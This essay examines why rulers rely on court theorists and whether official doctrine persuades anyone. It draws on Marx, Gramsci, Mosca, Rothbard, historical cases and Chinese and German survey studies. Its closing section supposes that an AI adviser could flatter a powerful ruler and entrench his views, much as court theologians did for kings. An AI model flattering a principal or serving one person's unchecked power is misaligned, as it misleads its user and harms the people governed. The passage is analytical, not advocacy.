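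The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2017) warns that activists and mass protest can occur together without one causing the other. Both are more likely where many people already hate the government, so active dissidents may be a sign of that hatred rather than the cause of the protests.

There is some direct testimony of their influence, though. Zbigniew Bujak, a Polish worker who later helped lead the Solidarity trade union, recalled in a note to an English edition of Havel's essay that it reached his tractor factory in 1979, when he and his friends felt they were at the end of the road. He said it gave them a reason to carry on. Strikes the next year created Solidarity, which soon had almost ten million members. Bujak was already an activist when he read the essay, but it may have kept him from giving up.

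The dissidents seem to have revealed more discontent than they created. In Kuran's model, revealing discontent can also cause a revolution, but only if other people are already close to opposing the regime openly, and in 1977 they were not. The dissidents probably had more influence on how power changed hands in 1989. Czechoslovakia had dissidents who were trusted by the crowds and ready to negotiate, whereas in Romania former communist officials took over.

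### Charter 08 and the letters against the war

In December 2008, 303 Chinese writers, lawyers and scholars published Charter 08, modelled on Charter 77. Like its model, it quoted the state's own promises, including a clause on human rights that the party had added to the constitution in 2004. But Charter 08 went further than Charter 77 and asked for separation of powers, free elections and an end to one-party rule, which made it easier for the party to treat the signatories as enemies. Police detained the literary critic Liu Xiaobo, one of the charter's main organizers, two days before its planned publication. Despite the censors, more than 10,000 people eventually signed. On Christmas Day 2009 a court sentenced Liu to eleven years for inciting subversion. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and his hosts in Oslo placed his medal on an empty chair. He died of liver cancer in custody in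 July 2017.

The Chinese Communist Party had several advantages that the Czechoslovak government lacked. The economy was growing fast, so fewer people may have been hiding opposition. The party did not depend on a foreign army, and in June 1989 it had shown that its own army would shoot protesters. It also controlled what people could see. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors allowed much harsh criticism of the government but, much as censors following Kuran's model would, removed posts that might draw a crowd, even posts that supported the government.

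Critics of a regime don't always succeed. In October 2022 a man named Peng Lifa hung banners from a Beijing bridge demanding an end to Covid controls and the removal of Xi Jinping. The police took him away at once, but photographs of the banners spread, and in late November protesters in several cities repeated his slogans. The government soon lifted the controls, but Xi remained in power.

These cases suggest that withdrawing support has an effect only if someone is able to refuse and other people notice. Sakharov could refuse partly because the Academy of Sciences never expelled him, so he kept an income and a title. Stalin's historians had no such protection. But if nobody sees a refusal, whether by a clerk or an AI system, other people can't learn from it how many would join them in refusing. De Baets (2024), in *Historians Resisting Tyranny*, disagrees in part. He argues that even a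 hidden act of resistance has at least one witness, the person who does it, and that a manuscript in a drawer may inspire readers decades later. That is a good reason to write the manuscript, but it doesn't help people decide whether to join a protest now. De Baets also points out that historians in dictatorships had good reason to destroy the evidence of their resistance, so there was probably more of it than the surviving evidence shows.

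On 24 February 2022, the day Putin invaded Ukraine, a Russian science newspaper published an open letter in which Russian scientists and science journalists said that Russia alone was responsible for the war. Several thousand people signed it under their own names. On 4 March the Russian parliament passed a law that punished "false information" about the army with up to fifteen years in prison, and the newspaper took the letter down. The same day, the Russian Union of Rectors published a statement supporting the war, signed by the heads of more than two hundred universities.

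Many of those who opposed the war then left the country. Emigration had helped to start the protests in East Germany in 1989, because seeing thousands leave through Hungary showed those at home how unhappy their neighbours were. In Russia it seems to have made protest less likely, by removing the people with the lowest thresholds for joining one. Some who stayed went to prison, among them the Marxist sociologist Boris Kagarlitsky, whom an appeal court sentenced to five years in February 2024. The following month officials announced that Putin had won re-election with 87 per cent of the vote. Even if they had counted honestly, the figure would not show how many Russians privately supported him.

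## Why rulers need theorists: explanations compared

Many Russian scientists signed a letter against the war in Ukraine, but many university heads signed a statement supporting it. Social theorists have tried since the 1840s to explain why rulers want such support and why intellectuals give it. A useful explanation should also help predict who decides what theorists conclude and when theorists stop supporting the ruler or regime.

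### Illusions and formulas

*The German Ideology*, which Marx wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1845 and 1846, traces a society's leading ideas to a division of labour inside its ruling class. Most members of the class are too busy running things to spend much time justifying themselves. A few, whom Marx called ideologists, make "the perfecting of the illusion of the class about itself" their living. The others mostly accept what the ideologists write, so the ruling class is the first audience for its own doctrine, much as rulers are in Barker's account.

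The same class controls what Marx called the means of mental production, so its ideas reach everyone else. He added that any class trying to take power has to present its own interest as the interest of society. This claim is partly true at first, because other people also gain when the old rulers go. Ideologists then restate the class's interest as a universal principle. For example, where the king, the aristocracy and the bourgeoisie are competing for power, ideologists declare the separation of powers an "eternal law".

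On this account, the position of the class determines what its theorists conclude. Ideologists may quarrel with the practical men, but Marx thought the quarrel "automatically comes to nothing" once the class is in danger, so we would expect theorists to side with their class in a crisis. The English clergy of 1688 fit this fairly well. The bishops defied James II, but most of the clergy soon swore allegiance to the king Parliament preferred, so they abandoned a ruler but not the landowning class. The nonjurors, who gave up their livings rather than swear the oath, fit badly. Marx's account is also too coarse to predict what a particular theorist will write. Abbot and Sibthorpe were clergymen of the same church under the same king, but they disagreed about the Forced Loan.

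The Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca, who published *The Ruling Class* in 1896, held that an organized minority governs every society, whoever owns the property, because a hundred men acting together can defeat a thousand dealt with one at a time. He called the legal and moral principle on which such a minority rests its power, such as divine right or the sovereignty of the people, a "political formula". He believed in neither of these principles, writing that nobody had ever seen the document in which God appointed the king and that elections do not ordinarily express the will of even a majority. But he denied that formulas were "mere quackeries" for tricking the masses. He thought people have a real need to govern, and to know they are governed, on a moral principle and not by force alone, and he wondered whether any society could hold together without an illusion of this kind.

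Mosca's theorist has to defend the existing rulers but must take his premises from what the public already believes. Mosca therefore expected similar formulas only among peoples with the same type of civilization. Communist governments from East Berlin to Beijing are a large exception, since they shared a formula across different civilizations. The Chinese Communist Party under Xi Jinping has since added the Chinese classics to its doctrine, as Mosca might have advised, but by then it had ruled for more than seventy years. Mosca's idea also gives little help in predicting when a theorist will defect. It does explain why a secure ruler might want a doctrine, because rulers as well as subjects feel the need Mosca described.

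### Gramsci on organizing consent

A formula has no effect in a village unless somebody brings it there. While in one of Mussolini's prisons, Antonio Gramsci, the leader of the Italian Communist Party, wrote about the people who do this. In *The Intellectuals*, Gramsci (1949) argued that everybody thinks, but only some people have the job of organizing and spreading ideas. He counted teachers, civil servants and village notaries as intellectuals, along with philosophers.

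Gramsci argued that every major class produces "organic" intellectuals as it develops. Capitalists need engineers, economists and people who can organize a new legal system and a new culture. But a rising class also finds intellectuals already at work, whom Gramsci called "traditional". The clergy had run schools, charity and justice for centuries, and held land on the same terms as the nobility. Lay judges, administrators and scholars later grew in number as kings became stronger. People in these professions feel they belong to an unbroken line that began long before the present rulers, so they believe they are independent of those rulers. Gramsci thought they were largely mistaken. He wrote that the philosopher Benedetto Croce felt close to Plato and Aristotle but did not hide his links with the industrialists Agnelli and Benni.

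Gramsci distinguished two ways in which a dominant class rules. It commands through the state, using courts and police. It also exercises hegemony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* describes as "intellectual and moral leadership", through the churches, newspapers and private associations of "civil society". Most people go along with the general direction the class gives to social life because its role in production brings it prestige. The state uses force on those who do not consent, and keeps more in reserve for a crisis in which consent fails.

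Gramsci put "spontaneous" in inverted commas when he wrote about this consent because producing it takes a great deal of work. Italian peasants dealt with the state mainly through the local priest, lawyer, notary or teacher, who explained the law to them and handled the officials. These men lived well enough that every peasant hoped one of his sons might become a priest, and the peasants both respected and resented them. Gramsci thought that peasants could not get far in any movement of their own unless some of these intellectuals moved too, which is why he called intellectuals the "deputies" of the dominant group. A party that wants power therefore has to win over the traditional intellectuals, and it does so faster if it trains its own organizers at the same time.

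The dominant group, then, sets the direction, and its deputies have some freedom in how they justify it. Traditional intellectuals are the most likely to defect, because they have their own institutions and professional pride. This matches several cases. The seven bishops could appeal to the law and history of their church, and Sakharov had the Academy of Sciences. Hitler's government did both things Gramsci described. It collected declarations of loyalty from established professors and gave the vacant chairs at Kiel to young men of its own.

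Gorbachev's advisers are harder to fit into this explanation. The party had educated, employed and promoted them, so they were its organic intellectuals if anyone was, yet they helped him end its monopoly on power. Croce is also hard to fit, because he published a protest against Fascism in 1925, although leading industrialists had come to terms with Mussolini. He was rich and did not need a post, which may explain his conduct better than his connections do.

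### Could intellectuals stand apart, or rule?

Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist who taught in Germany, took the independence of intellectuals more seriously. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), he argued that every political outlook is partial because it reflects its holders' social position. A landowner and a factory worker each notice things that the other misses. Mannheim thought somebody had to combine these outlooks, which requires choosing what is worth keeping as well as finding a compromise. He thought "free-floating" intellectuals could do this because they come from many classes and share an education that exposes them to opposing views. Marada (1994), in *Intelektuálové a ideologie*, explains that Mannheim wanted a more rational politics and needed to point to an actual group that could bring it about.

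If Mannheim was right, some intellectuals can reach conclusions that no ruler has chosen for them, and will defect when they find the ruler's case is bad. Gramsci would have called this the old illusion of the traditional intellectuals. Mannheim claimed only that they were relatively unattached, but even relative independence depends on who can dismiss them. Mannheim himself lost his chair at Frankfurt in 1933 under the Nazi civil service law. Yakovlev, after his years in Canada, perhaps came closest to what Mannheim hoped for, but he was hardly unattached, and he could use what he had learned only because the party took him back.

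In *The Intellectuals on the Road to Class Power*, written in Hungary in 1973 and 1974, the novelist György Konrád and the sociologist Iván Szelényi suggested that intellectuals in communist countries might want more than independence. Under capitalism, they argued, an owner can justify a decision by saying the property is his. Under state socialism, officials collect most of what the economy produces and decide where it should go, so they have to claim to know what society needs, and educated people specialize in such claims. Konrád and Szelényi concluded that the intelligentsia was moving from justifying power towards holding it.

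Their evidence included their own finding from the 1960s that most new state flats went to people close to the party or the government, many of them well-educated professionals, in a country that called itself a dictatorship of the proletariat. Szelényi describes this research in the interview *The world in 2025 from a Weberian-Polányian perspective* (Szelényi, Melegh and Mihályi, 2025) and recalls that his audience murmured when he lectured on it.

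According to Kovacs (1991), in *Hungary*, the police arrested both men a few days after they finished the manuscript, and Szelényi went into exile. The book ended by predicting that intellectuals would not have power as a class until an East European publisher accepted it. A state-owned firm in Budapest published it in November 1989. Kovacs noted that by 1991 the president of Hungary was a writer of fiction, the prime minister was a historian of medicine, and professors of history ran the foreign and defence ministries.

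Looking back, Szelenyi (1990) judged the prediction correct, with qualifications. He thought it was most accurate about party officials. Under János Kádár, who led Hungary from 1956 to 1988, the party had recruited young professionals to replace officials from the working class and peasantry. The new recruits expected their skills to earn them more at a multinational company than in a party office, so they had little reason to fight for the party when it got into trouble. Marx had expected a ruling class and its ideologists to unite when threatened, but these professionals left. A Marxist could reply that some managers were turning the state firms they ran into their own property, as Szelenyi also reported. These managers may have given up the regime to keep their position.

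Szelényi doubted in 1990 that intellectuals would keep their new power, and he has since become more critical of his book with Konrád. He now says the two of them never thought intellectuals had become the ruling class, only that some wanted to. He also says they were wrong to expect Kádár to let intellectuals influence decisions. The Soviet evidence supports this more modest version, since the experts who drafted Khrushchev's Programme could not even keep his figures out of it.

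Szelényi also recalls a meeting in July 2014 with Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. Orbán sent for him and spent two and a half hours on the faults of liberalism, doing most of the talking. Szelényi agreed that the state sometimes has to overrule individuals, as when it makes them wear seat belts, but asked who was to decide what society's interest was. Orbán answered that "we" had a better idea because "we serve the whole of society". A day or two later he gave a speech announcing that he was building an illiberal state. Szelényi concluded that Orbán doesn't need a circle of intellectuals to tell him what is good for Hungary. However, this is one man's recollection, and Orbán did seek a famous sociologist's opinion before giving the speech.

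### Rothbard's bargain

The American libertarian economist Murray Rothbard thought that intellectuals serve the state because it pays them. He regarded the state as a small group that takes other people's property by force and therefore needs most of its subjects to at least tolerate it. In *For a New Liberty*, published by the Mises Institute, he described the state's alliance with intellectuals as a quid pro quo. In return for moulding opinion, intellectuals get what another of his works, reprinted by Mises Wire, calls a "secure and permanent berth". On the open market, they would depend on a public that mostly takes no interest in ideas.

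Rulers have often made such offers. Gramsci, citing Suetonius, noted that Julius Caesar gave citizenship to doctors and teachers of the liberal arts who lived in Rome, so that they would stay and others would come. Hungarian intellectuals under Kádár expected flats and priority health care in return for loyalty and managerial work.

Rothbard also described what the state gets in return from theorists. In passages quoted in the Mises Institute's *Rothbard on the Court Intellectuals*, he wrote that they make a government seem inevitable, and resistance pointless, by presenting it as the result of the laws of history. Soviet theorists presented their government this way. Experts can also argue that a subject is too difficult for the public. Rothbard's example was McGeorge Bundy, who in 1951 attacked Senator Robert Taft for opening a public debate on the Korean War.

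In a trade like this, the buyer decides the conclusion, and the theorist defects when the money stops or someone else offers more. That describes Manwaring's career and the political technologists' business, but not the nonjurors or Sakharov, who had as secure a position as the Soviet state could offer and lost much of it by speaking out. Salaries also didn't reliably buy public support in Germany, where most professors worked for the state but only a minority signed the 1933 declaration for Hitler.

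Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a follower of Rothbard, went further in the Mises Institute's *The Great Fiction* and argued that the state has to employ essentially all intellectuals, even those in remote subjects. Charles I, however, used only a few preachers. Communist Czechoslovakia came close to employing everybody, and it mainly gained the power to dismiss them. Few of the actors and singers who signed the Anti-Charter can have thought they were selling their support, since refusing would have lost them the only employer they had.

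### The cases side by side

| Regime | Who fixed the conclusion | What theorists added | Effect on the ruler's conduct | What dissenting theorists risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart England | The king, though some clergy went beyond what he asked | A general rule against resistance | Slight; James I publicly accepted legal limits on taxation | Loss of office |
| France under Louis XIV | The king | A duty to govern by reason, which nobody could enforce | Brief, over his mistress in 1675 | Little in Bossuet's case |
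| Soviet Union under Stalin | Stalin | Most of the narrative, which he then rewrote | Limited what he could say more than what he could do | Arrest or death, which loyal theorists risked too |
| Soviet Union after Stalin | The party leadership | New stages of socialism, and later a case for reform | Small before Gorbachev, considerable under him | Loss of post, or exile |
| Nazi Germany | Hitler | General principles that covered his particular acts | None that anyone has shown | Dismissal or worse; rivals also attacked loyal jurists |
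| China under Xi | Xi and the party leadership | Numbered headings, classical sources, textbooks | Possible on welfare, none on ending Covid controls | Expulsion or prison |
| Russia under Putin | Putin and his staff | Slogans, and later school and university courses | Probable on Ukraine, and harmful | Little at first; prison or emigration since 2022 |

The table leaves out some disagreement about the evidence, especially on Gorbachev and Xi. Outsiders know about their meetings with advisers mainly from interested parties.

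Theorists worked with different materials. A clergyman had to argue from Scripture, which the king could not change, so other clergymen could cite passages against him. Party historians made claims about events, and a document or a new trial could prove them wrong. Jurists wrote rules that courts could apply to people the ruler had never heard of, as happened to the film director Erik Charell. Surkov and the other political technologists wrote phrases on request that committed Putin to very little.

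It is harder to tell which theorists are believers and which are only doing a job. Gürpınar asks whether autocracies believe in themselves, and discusses Bukharin's confession at his trial in 1938. In Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, a man who still believes in the party makes a similar confession as his last service to it. Bukharin's biographer Stephen Cohen thought Bukharin confessed to save his wife and small child. Historians disagree about Bukharin even though they know his life well, so nobody should be very confident about the private views of Xi's theorists.

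Gürpınar also thinks that when an ideology stays in power for a long time, believers who want to transform the world give way to functionaries who only want to keep order. Khrushchev had real faith in the Soviet future, but under Brezhnev it was enough to observe the rituals. Russia since 2000 has moved in the other direction, from consultants' slogans to compulsory lessons. A ruler can easily replace the work of hired theorists, but he is unlikely to learn anything from them. Believers are more troublesome, because they may think the doctrine binds the ruler too, as Sancroft and his fellow bishops did.

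Several rulers wrote their own theory. Stalin spent a summer on a textbook, and James VI and Putin wrote at length about their right to what they claimed. These cases don't fit Marx's view that active men have no time for theory, or Rothbard's bargain, since there was nobody to pay. Szelényi's explanation, at least for Stalin, is that he was an intellectual too, and had done some serious thinking about nationality before he became more interested in power. Mosca's more general explanation is that a ruler who needs to feel that he governs on a moral principle may not trust anyone else to state it.

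### When doctrine changed what a ruler did

The clearest improvement is Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles. James I corrected Bishop Harsnett's sermon and told Parliament that the law limited what he could take from his subjects. Louis XIV sent Madame de Montespan away from court for a few months. There may well be unrecorded cases, because a ruler who quietly drops a bad idea leaves no trace of it.

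In all three cases, someone the ruler did not control had something he wanted. James needed Parliament to vote him taxes. Louis could not easily defy his priests at Easter, because the whole court would have noticed if he did not take communion. Gorbachev wanted a treaty, which the American government could refuse to sign. Argument had much less effect when a ruler could get what he wanted from someone more obliging. Charles I turned from Abbot to Laud, and Louis's confessor found theologians who approved of the new tax. Mosca, who called himself an anti-democrat but a liberal, drew a similar lesson from history in general. He thought power became dangerous when it came from a single source, even an elected one, and wanted a ruling class whose members differed in their origins and interests.

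It also helped if others could tell whether the ruler had complied. Anyone could see whether Madame de Montespan was at court, or whether Soviet negotiators were still insisting on limits to missile defence, but there was no way to check whether Louis was governing by reason, or whether Hitler was being true to the mission of the German people.

Gorbachev and Louis were uneasy before anyone advised them. The Soviet position at Reykjavik had produced no agreement, and Louis seems to have feared for his soul. Putin showed no such doubt about Ukraine in 2021. He had written the essay himself, and his ministers and intelligence chiefs owed their jobs to him. Ukrainians were best placed to correct him, but under his doctrine they were not a separate people.

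Rulers can also avoid being held to a doctrine by refusing to make it law, as Hitler did when he left unsigned the criminal code his lawyers had drafted.

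## Does official doctrine persuade anyone?

Marx, Gramsci and Rothbard disagreed about why intellectuals serve rulers, but they all assumed that ordinary people come to accept much of what these intellectuals write. Historians can seldom check this, because hardly anyone recorded how audiences responded, for example what the judges at Northampton thought of Sibthorpe's sermon. Survey researchers can check it better if they can compare people who were taught a regime's doctrine with similar people who were not.

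### New textbooks in China

From 2004 to 2010 China introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, a few provinces at a time. Pupils who entered school in the year of the change used the new books, while those a year ahead of them kept the old ones until they graduated. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this timing to measure what the books did. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, from 29 provinces, and fitted a model that in essence is

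attitude = cohort average + province average + β × (1 for the new books, 0 for the old)

The cohort average accounts for nationwide differences between one year's students and the next, and the province average accounts for lasting differences between provinces such as Hunan and Hebei. β is the change that appeared in a province just when the new books arrived.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of letting ordinary voters decide everything, as the government had intended. Most of these shifts were modest, between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of students who adopted the government's view because of the new books, among those who would not otherwise have held it.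 If 40 students in a hundred would have held a view anyway, and 44 held it after using the new books, the rate is 4 out of the other 60, or about 7 per cent. The median rate across all questions was 8 per cent. An earlier study had put the rate for Fox News, the conservative American television channel, at 3 to 8 per cent.

The books failed on some subjects. Students became no keener on protecting the environment, and their sense of national identity hardly changed. They also did not become significantly more active in politics, though students in Beijing have few chances to take part.

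The new books may have taught students which answers were safe without changing what they thought. But the students were quite willing to criticize, and 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale. Their trust in banks and foreign investors did not rise with the new books, so they had not simply become more agreeable. Some of the effect may have come from information. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones were more likely to know that villages elect their heads. Learning that fact could make China seem more democratic even to students who were not persuaded by the theory.

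*Curriculum, Political Participation, and Career Choice* (2025) used the same staggered reform and a national survey of college students to study behaviour. It found that the new curriculum made them 14 per cent more likely to join the Communist Party and 15 per cent more likely to get a state-sector job after graduating. Joining is weak evidence of conviction because party membership helps a career, but the new curriculum evidently made party membership and state jobs more attractive or easier to get.

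### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for effects that had lasted half a century, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 per cent of Germans born in the 1930s met this test, compared with 3.6 per cent of everyone else. Old age cannot explain the difference, because people born in the 1920s did not show the same peak. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical men born in the 1920s had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

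Growing up under the Nazis had a larger effect where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914. By one estimate, it raised the share of committed antisemites by about 5 percentage points in towns where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had won a tenth of the vote. This supports Beetham and Mosca, who thought that a justification has to build on what people already believe. But even 5 points is more than the share of committed antisemites in the rest of the population, so the teaching also worked where antisemitism had less prior support.

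Voigtländer and Voth attribute the effect to schools and the Hitler Youth by elimination, because the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict how far its children's attitudes shifted. However, almost every German child went to school and had to join the Hitler Youth, so they had no comparison group that escaped both. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation.

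Nazi teaching of children was simple and constant. The official handbook for instructing the Hitler Youth gave 45 of its 105 pages to race. A child of eight could learn to hate Jews without a theory of the Führer's constitutional position, so the work of jurists such as Ernst Rudolf Huber and Carl Schmitt does not explain the result.

### Concealed answers about the Chinese party

In most surveys in China, around nine people in ten say they trust the central government. Some of them may be hiding their real views, which Kuran called preference falsification, so researchers have tried asking in ways that conceal each person's answer.

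In a list experiment, researchers divide people at random into two groups and ask each person how many items on a list they agree with, but not which ones. The second group's list has an extra, sensitive item. If the first group agrees with 2.0 items on average and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70 per cent agree with the sensitive item, although nobody can tell which individuals do.

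Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, ran a list experiment on 1,602 Chinese internet users in the spring of 2018. They asked people how many of the items on a list they trusted. The ordinary items on one list were neighbours, colleagues, drug users and the police.

| Statement | Direct question | List experiment | 95% interval for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 56–97% |
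| Trusts local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 46–88% |
| Supports ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 18–57% |

The third row leaves out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. List experiments are imprecise, as the intervals show, and the direct figure falls outside the interval only on the term limit. Earlier list experiments on trust in China's national leadership found gaps of 4, 25 and 28 points. Fear is a likely reason for exaggeration, but people may also praise the central government out of politeness, since those who habitually adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in it more than other people did.

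Truex (2025) reviews this work in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* and concludes that support for the party is broad but exaggerated. He warns that most of the list experiments used online panels, which overrepresent young, urban and educated people, and that he has never seen a survey that adequately covered Tibetans or Uyghurs.

Even if three quarters of Chinese people trust their government, doctrine may have little to do with it. According to Truex, some scholars attribute this support to economic growth, especially in people's own incomes, and others to Confucian respect for authority. The result on the term limit is also evidence against doctrine's influence. A few weeks after the legislature abolished the limit and added Xi Jinping Thought to the constitution, Nicholson and Huang did not find majority support for the abolition, even though their respondents mostly trusted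 the government.

Governments rarely rely on doctrine alone. The political scientists Christian von Soest and Julia Grauvogel (2017) asked experts how non-democratic governments in 98 countries had justified their rule between 1991 and 2010. Closed regimes relied most on ideology, founding myths and the leader's personal qualities, while those that held elections put more weight on their procedures. Both kinds also claimed to provide prosperity and security. Marcus Tannenberg and colleagues (2021) published experts' ratings of such claims for 183 countries from 1900 to 2019, covering ideology, the leader, performance and legal procedure. The experts in both projects judged only what governments claimed, not whether anyone agreed.

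### Obedience without belief

Official praise of Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000, included the claim that he was the country's "premier pharmacist". The American political scientist Lisa Wedeen, who did fieldwork there, argued in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) that hardly anyone believed such claims, even the people who wrote them, but that the cult still helped Assad to rule. Syrians had to behave "as if" they revered him. Each person who repeated an absurd claim showed that the regime could make people do so. Those who heard it learned that their neighbours would comply too, and those who had joined in could no longer feel blameless.

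Havel thought his greengrocer's slogan had to sound respectable. Wedeen argues that an absurd claim works better, because someone might sincerely agree with a reasonable one.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) translates a story by the historian Sima Qian that Chinese readers have known for two thousand years. In 207 BCE Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty, was planning a revolt and did not know whether the court officials would obey him. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials what it was. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, and the rest were terrified of him. Sima Qian wrote about a century later under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, so hostility to the Qin may have shaped the story. If it is true, Zhao Gao was finding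 out which officials would lie for him, not trying to convince anyone that the deer was a horse. The officials also learned which of their colleagues would lie for him.

The test did not secure Zhao Gao for long. He forced the emperor to kill himself, but the next ruler had him killed within weeks. In Syria, the effect of the cult is hard to separate from that of the violence behind it, because Assad's army had killed many thousands of people in Hama in 1982. A Syrian who praised Assad as the "premier pharmacist" may have been thinking of Hama rather than of what his neighbours were saying.

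In a 2015 study described in Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang tried to measure the effect of such displays by looking at compulsory political courses at a Chinese university. Only 8 per cent of the students said they studied for them even somewhat actively. Those who remembered more of the content were no more satisfied with the government than the others, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang's explanation is that the courses convinced them that the government was strong, not that it was good. It may also be that cautious students both listen more carefully and avoid trouble.

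*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports an experiment from April 2016 in which Huang randomly assigned 598 people from a Chinese crowd-working website to four groups. One read a gushing poem to Xi by an editor at the state news agency. Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticized Xi's demands on the media. A third read a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala. The fourth, the control group, read nothing. Taken together, the people who read propaganda thought worse of their country and government than the control group did, and were more interested in moving abroad. But they were also less willing to protest, by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

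The readers might just have become more careful about what they told a survey. If so, they should also have hidden their low opinion of the government, although admitting a wish to protest is riskier. The experiment measured only immediate reactions, and Huang suspects that such propaganda harms a regime in the long run, if its power ever weakens.

These results seem to contradict the textbook results, but the material was different. The textbooks explained institutions over three years to teenagers who had to pass an examination on the subject, while the poem encouraged adults to admire Xi. *Twisted tongue* links crude propaganda to the domination of junior officials as well as the public. Officials are a likely target because, like Zhao Gao's courtiers, they are watched by their superiors and could lose their posts.

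### Whether ideology binds the rulers

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued that ruling ideas have mainly affected the ruling class. Medieval landowners needed to pass their estates on undivided, and the church's teaching on marriage, chastity and legitimate birth helped settle who would inherit. Peasants had little to leave. They mixed Christianity with magic, and the clergy lacked the means to teach them much doctrine. In nineteenth-century Britain, the middle class believed in individual enterprise, while many workers joined unions and held other views. Workers obeyed mostly because they needed wages, a pressure Marx had called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations.

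This fits Barker's claim that rulers legitimate themselves mainly in their own eyes, and it explains why a regime can last for decades among people who ignore its theorists. But historians have found more belief among ordinary people than the three sociologists allowed. Eamon Duffy, in *The Stripping of the Altars* (1992), showed how much English villagers knew about their religion before the Reformation, and how willingly they paid for it. In 1536 tens of thousands of people in the north of England rose against the closing of the monasteries. They swore loyalty to Henry VIII and blamed his ministers, so they seem to have accepted both the church's teaching and the king's right to rule.

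Russian peasants who rebelled in 1773 followed a Cossack, Emelian Pugachev, who claimed to be the dead tsar Peter III. They would hardly have needed a false tsar if they cared nothing for a tsar's right to rule. But the historian Daniel Field warned that peasants sometimes professed a simple faith in the tsar because it protected them from punishment, and the officials who reported this may have been glad to believe them. In England, the crowds who rioted in support of the clergyman Henry Sacheverell in 1710 were also defending a doctrine of obedience, though some simply disliked the government and religious dissenters.

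Ideology does not always keep rulers loyal either. Hungary's young party officials had studied Marxism-Leninism for years, yet they readily left the party when they could earn more elsewhere. Hearing doctrine did not make them loyal, even though Abercrombie, Hill and Turner were probably right that the people at the top hear the most of it. The northern rebels and Pugachev's followers believed that the king or tsar was their rightful ruler, and Filmer's argument about Adam's heirs would have added nothing to that belief.

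### Who reads the theorists

None of the surveys and experiments isolates the effect of a learned argument. Cantoni and colleagues left the philosophy textbook out of their comparison because they thought it "too nebulous" to connect with the government's aims. Huang's poem and editorial contained little reasoning. Research on the media is about how regimes deliver a message, not how well it is argued. For example, *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, a 2025 working paper, finds that mixing propaganda with entertainment puts off serious readers. To test the doctrine itself, a researcher could give one group a bare claim, such as that the party must lead everything, and another group the same claim with its theoretical justification.

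Theorists may still influence the public indirectly, through textbooks that simplify their work. But the evidence from China and Germany suggests that official doctrine persuades mainly because students learn it young, hear it repeatedly and are examined on it, all of which schools can arrange even when the theory is poor.

Doctrine most clearly reaches officials and people who hope to become officials, because they have to study it and their superiors notice mistakes. The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China* reports that party officials embrace socialism, that students and businesspeople hold a wider range of views, and that peasants find the official ideology remote and irrelevant. Officials have strong reasons to say they embrace it, so this is better evidence of who has learned the doctrine than of who believes it. The Soviet youth-league members whom Yurchak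 described had also learned their doctrine, but they voted for resolutions without listening to them.

Rulers cannot be surveyed, so the evidence on whether official doctrine persuades them comes from single cases. Examples are Louis XIV's relief when theologians told him that he already owned everything his subjects had, and the small army that Putin sent to take Kyiv.

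## How far the precedent fits AI advisers

Many people now ask AI models for advice, including on whether they have behaved well, so researchers can randomly assign people to flattering or honest models. They cannot run that experiment with kings and theologians. Presidents and company owners can also ask AI models for advice, and some of them may come to control models that follow no one else's instructions.

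Such a model might do for a powerful person what court theologians did for kings. The argument has three premises:

1. A powerful person directs an AI system that does what he asks.
2. The system can defend any view better than a human theorist could.
3. People who keep hearing good arguments for what they already believe become surer of it and less willing to revise it.

If all three are true, a ruler who reflects on his values with the system's help will probably entrench them, even if he sincerely means to think them through.

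The second premise alone does not favour this conclusion, because a system that can defend any view can also attack it. Much depends on what the ruler asks for and whether the system flatters him without being asked.

### Would a secure ruler want honest advice?

Some writers on AI expect AI advisers to make rulers better. They point out that human courtiers lied out of fear or ambition. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev to triple its meat deliveries within a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying meat from other regions, and he killed himself the next year when production collapsed. An AI system has no post to lose, so it would have no such reason to mislead.

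These optimists also think that rulers have mostly been cruel for practical reasons. They feared rivals who might kill them and their families, and they needed the land and labour they took. A ruler whose AI systems kept him safe and made him immensely rich would have neither motive, and he could be generous while giving up almost nothing. He would also have decades to think, with an adviser that could tell him whether his critics were right. A system has to distinguish truth from wishful thinking to plan brilliantly, so the optimists expect it to flatter him only if he tells it to. He would remember giving that order, whereas people who deceive themselves in the ordinary way usually don't notice.

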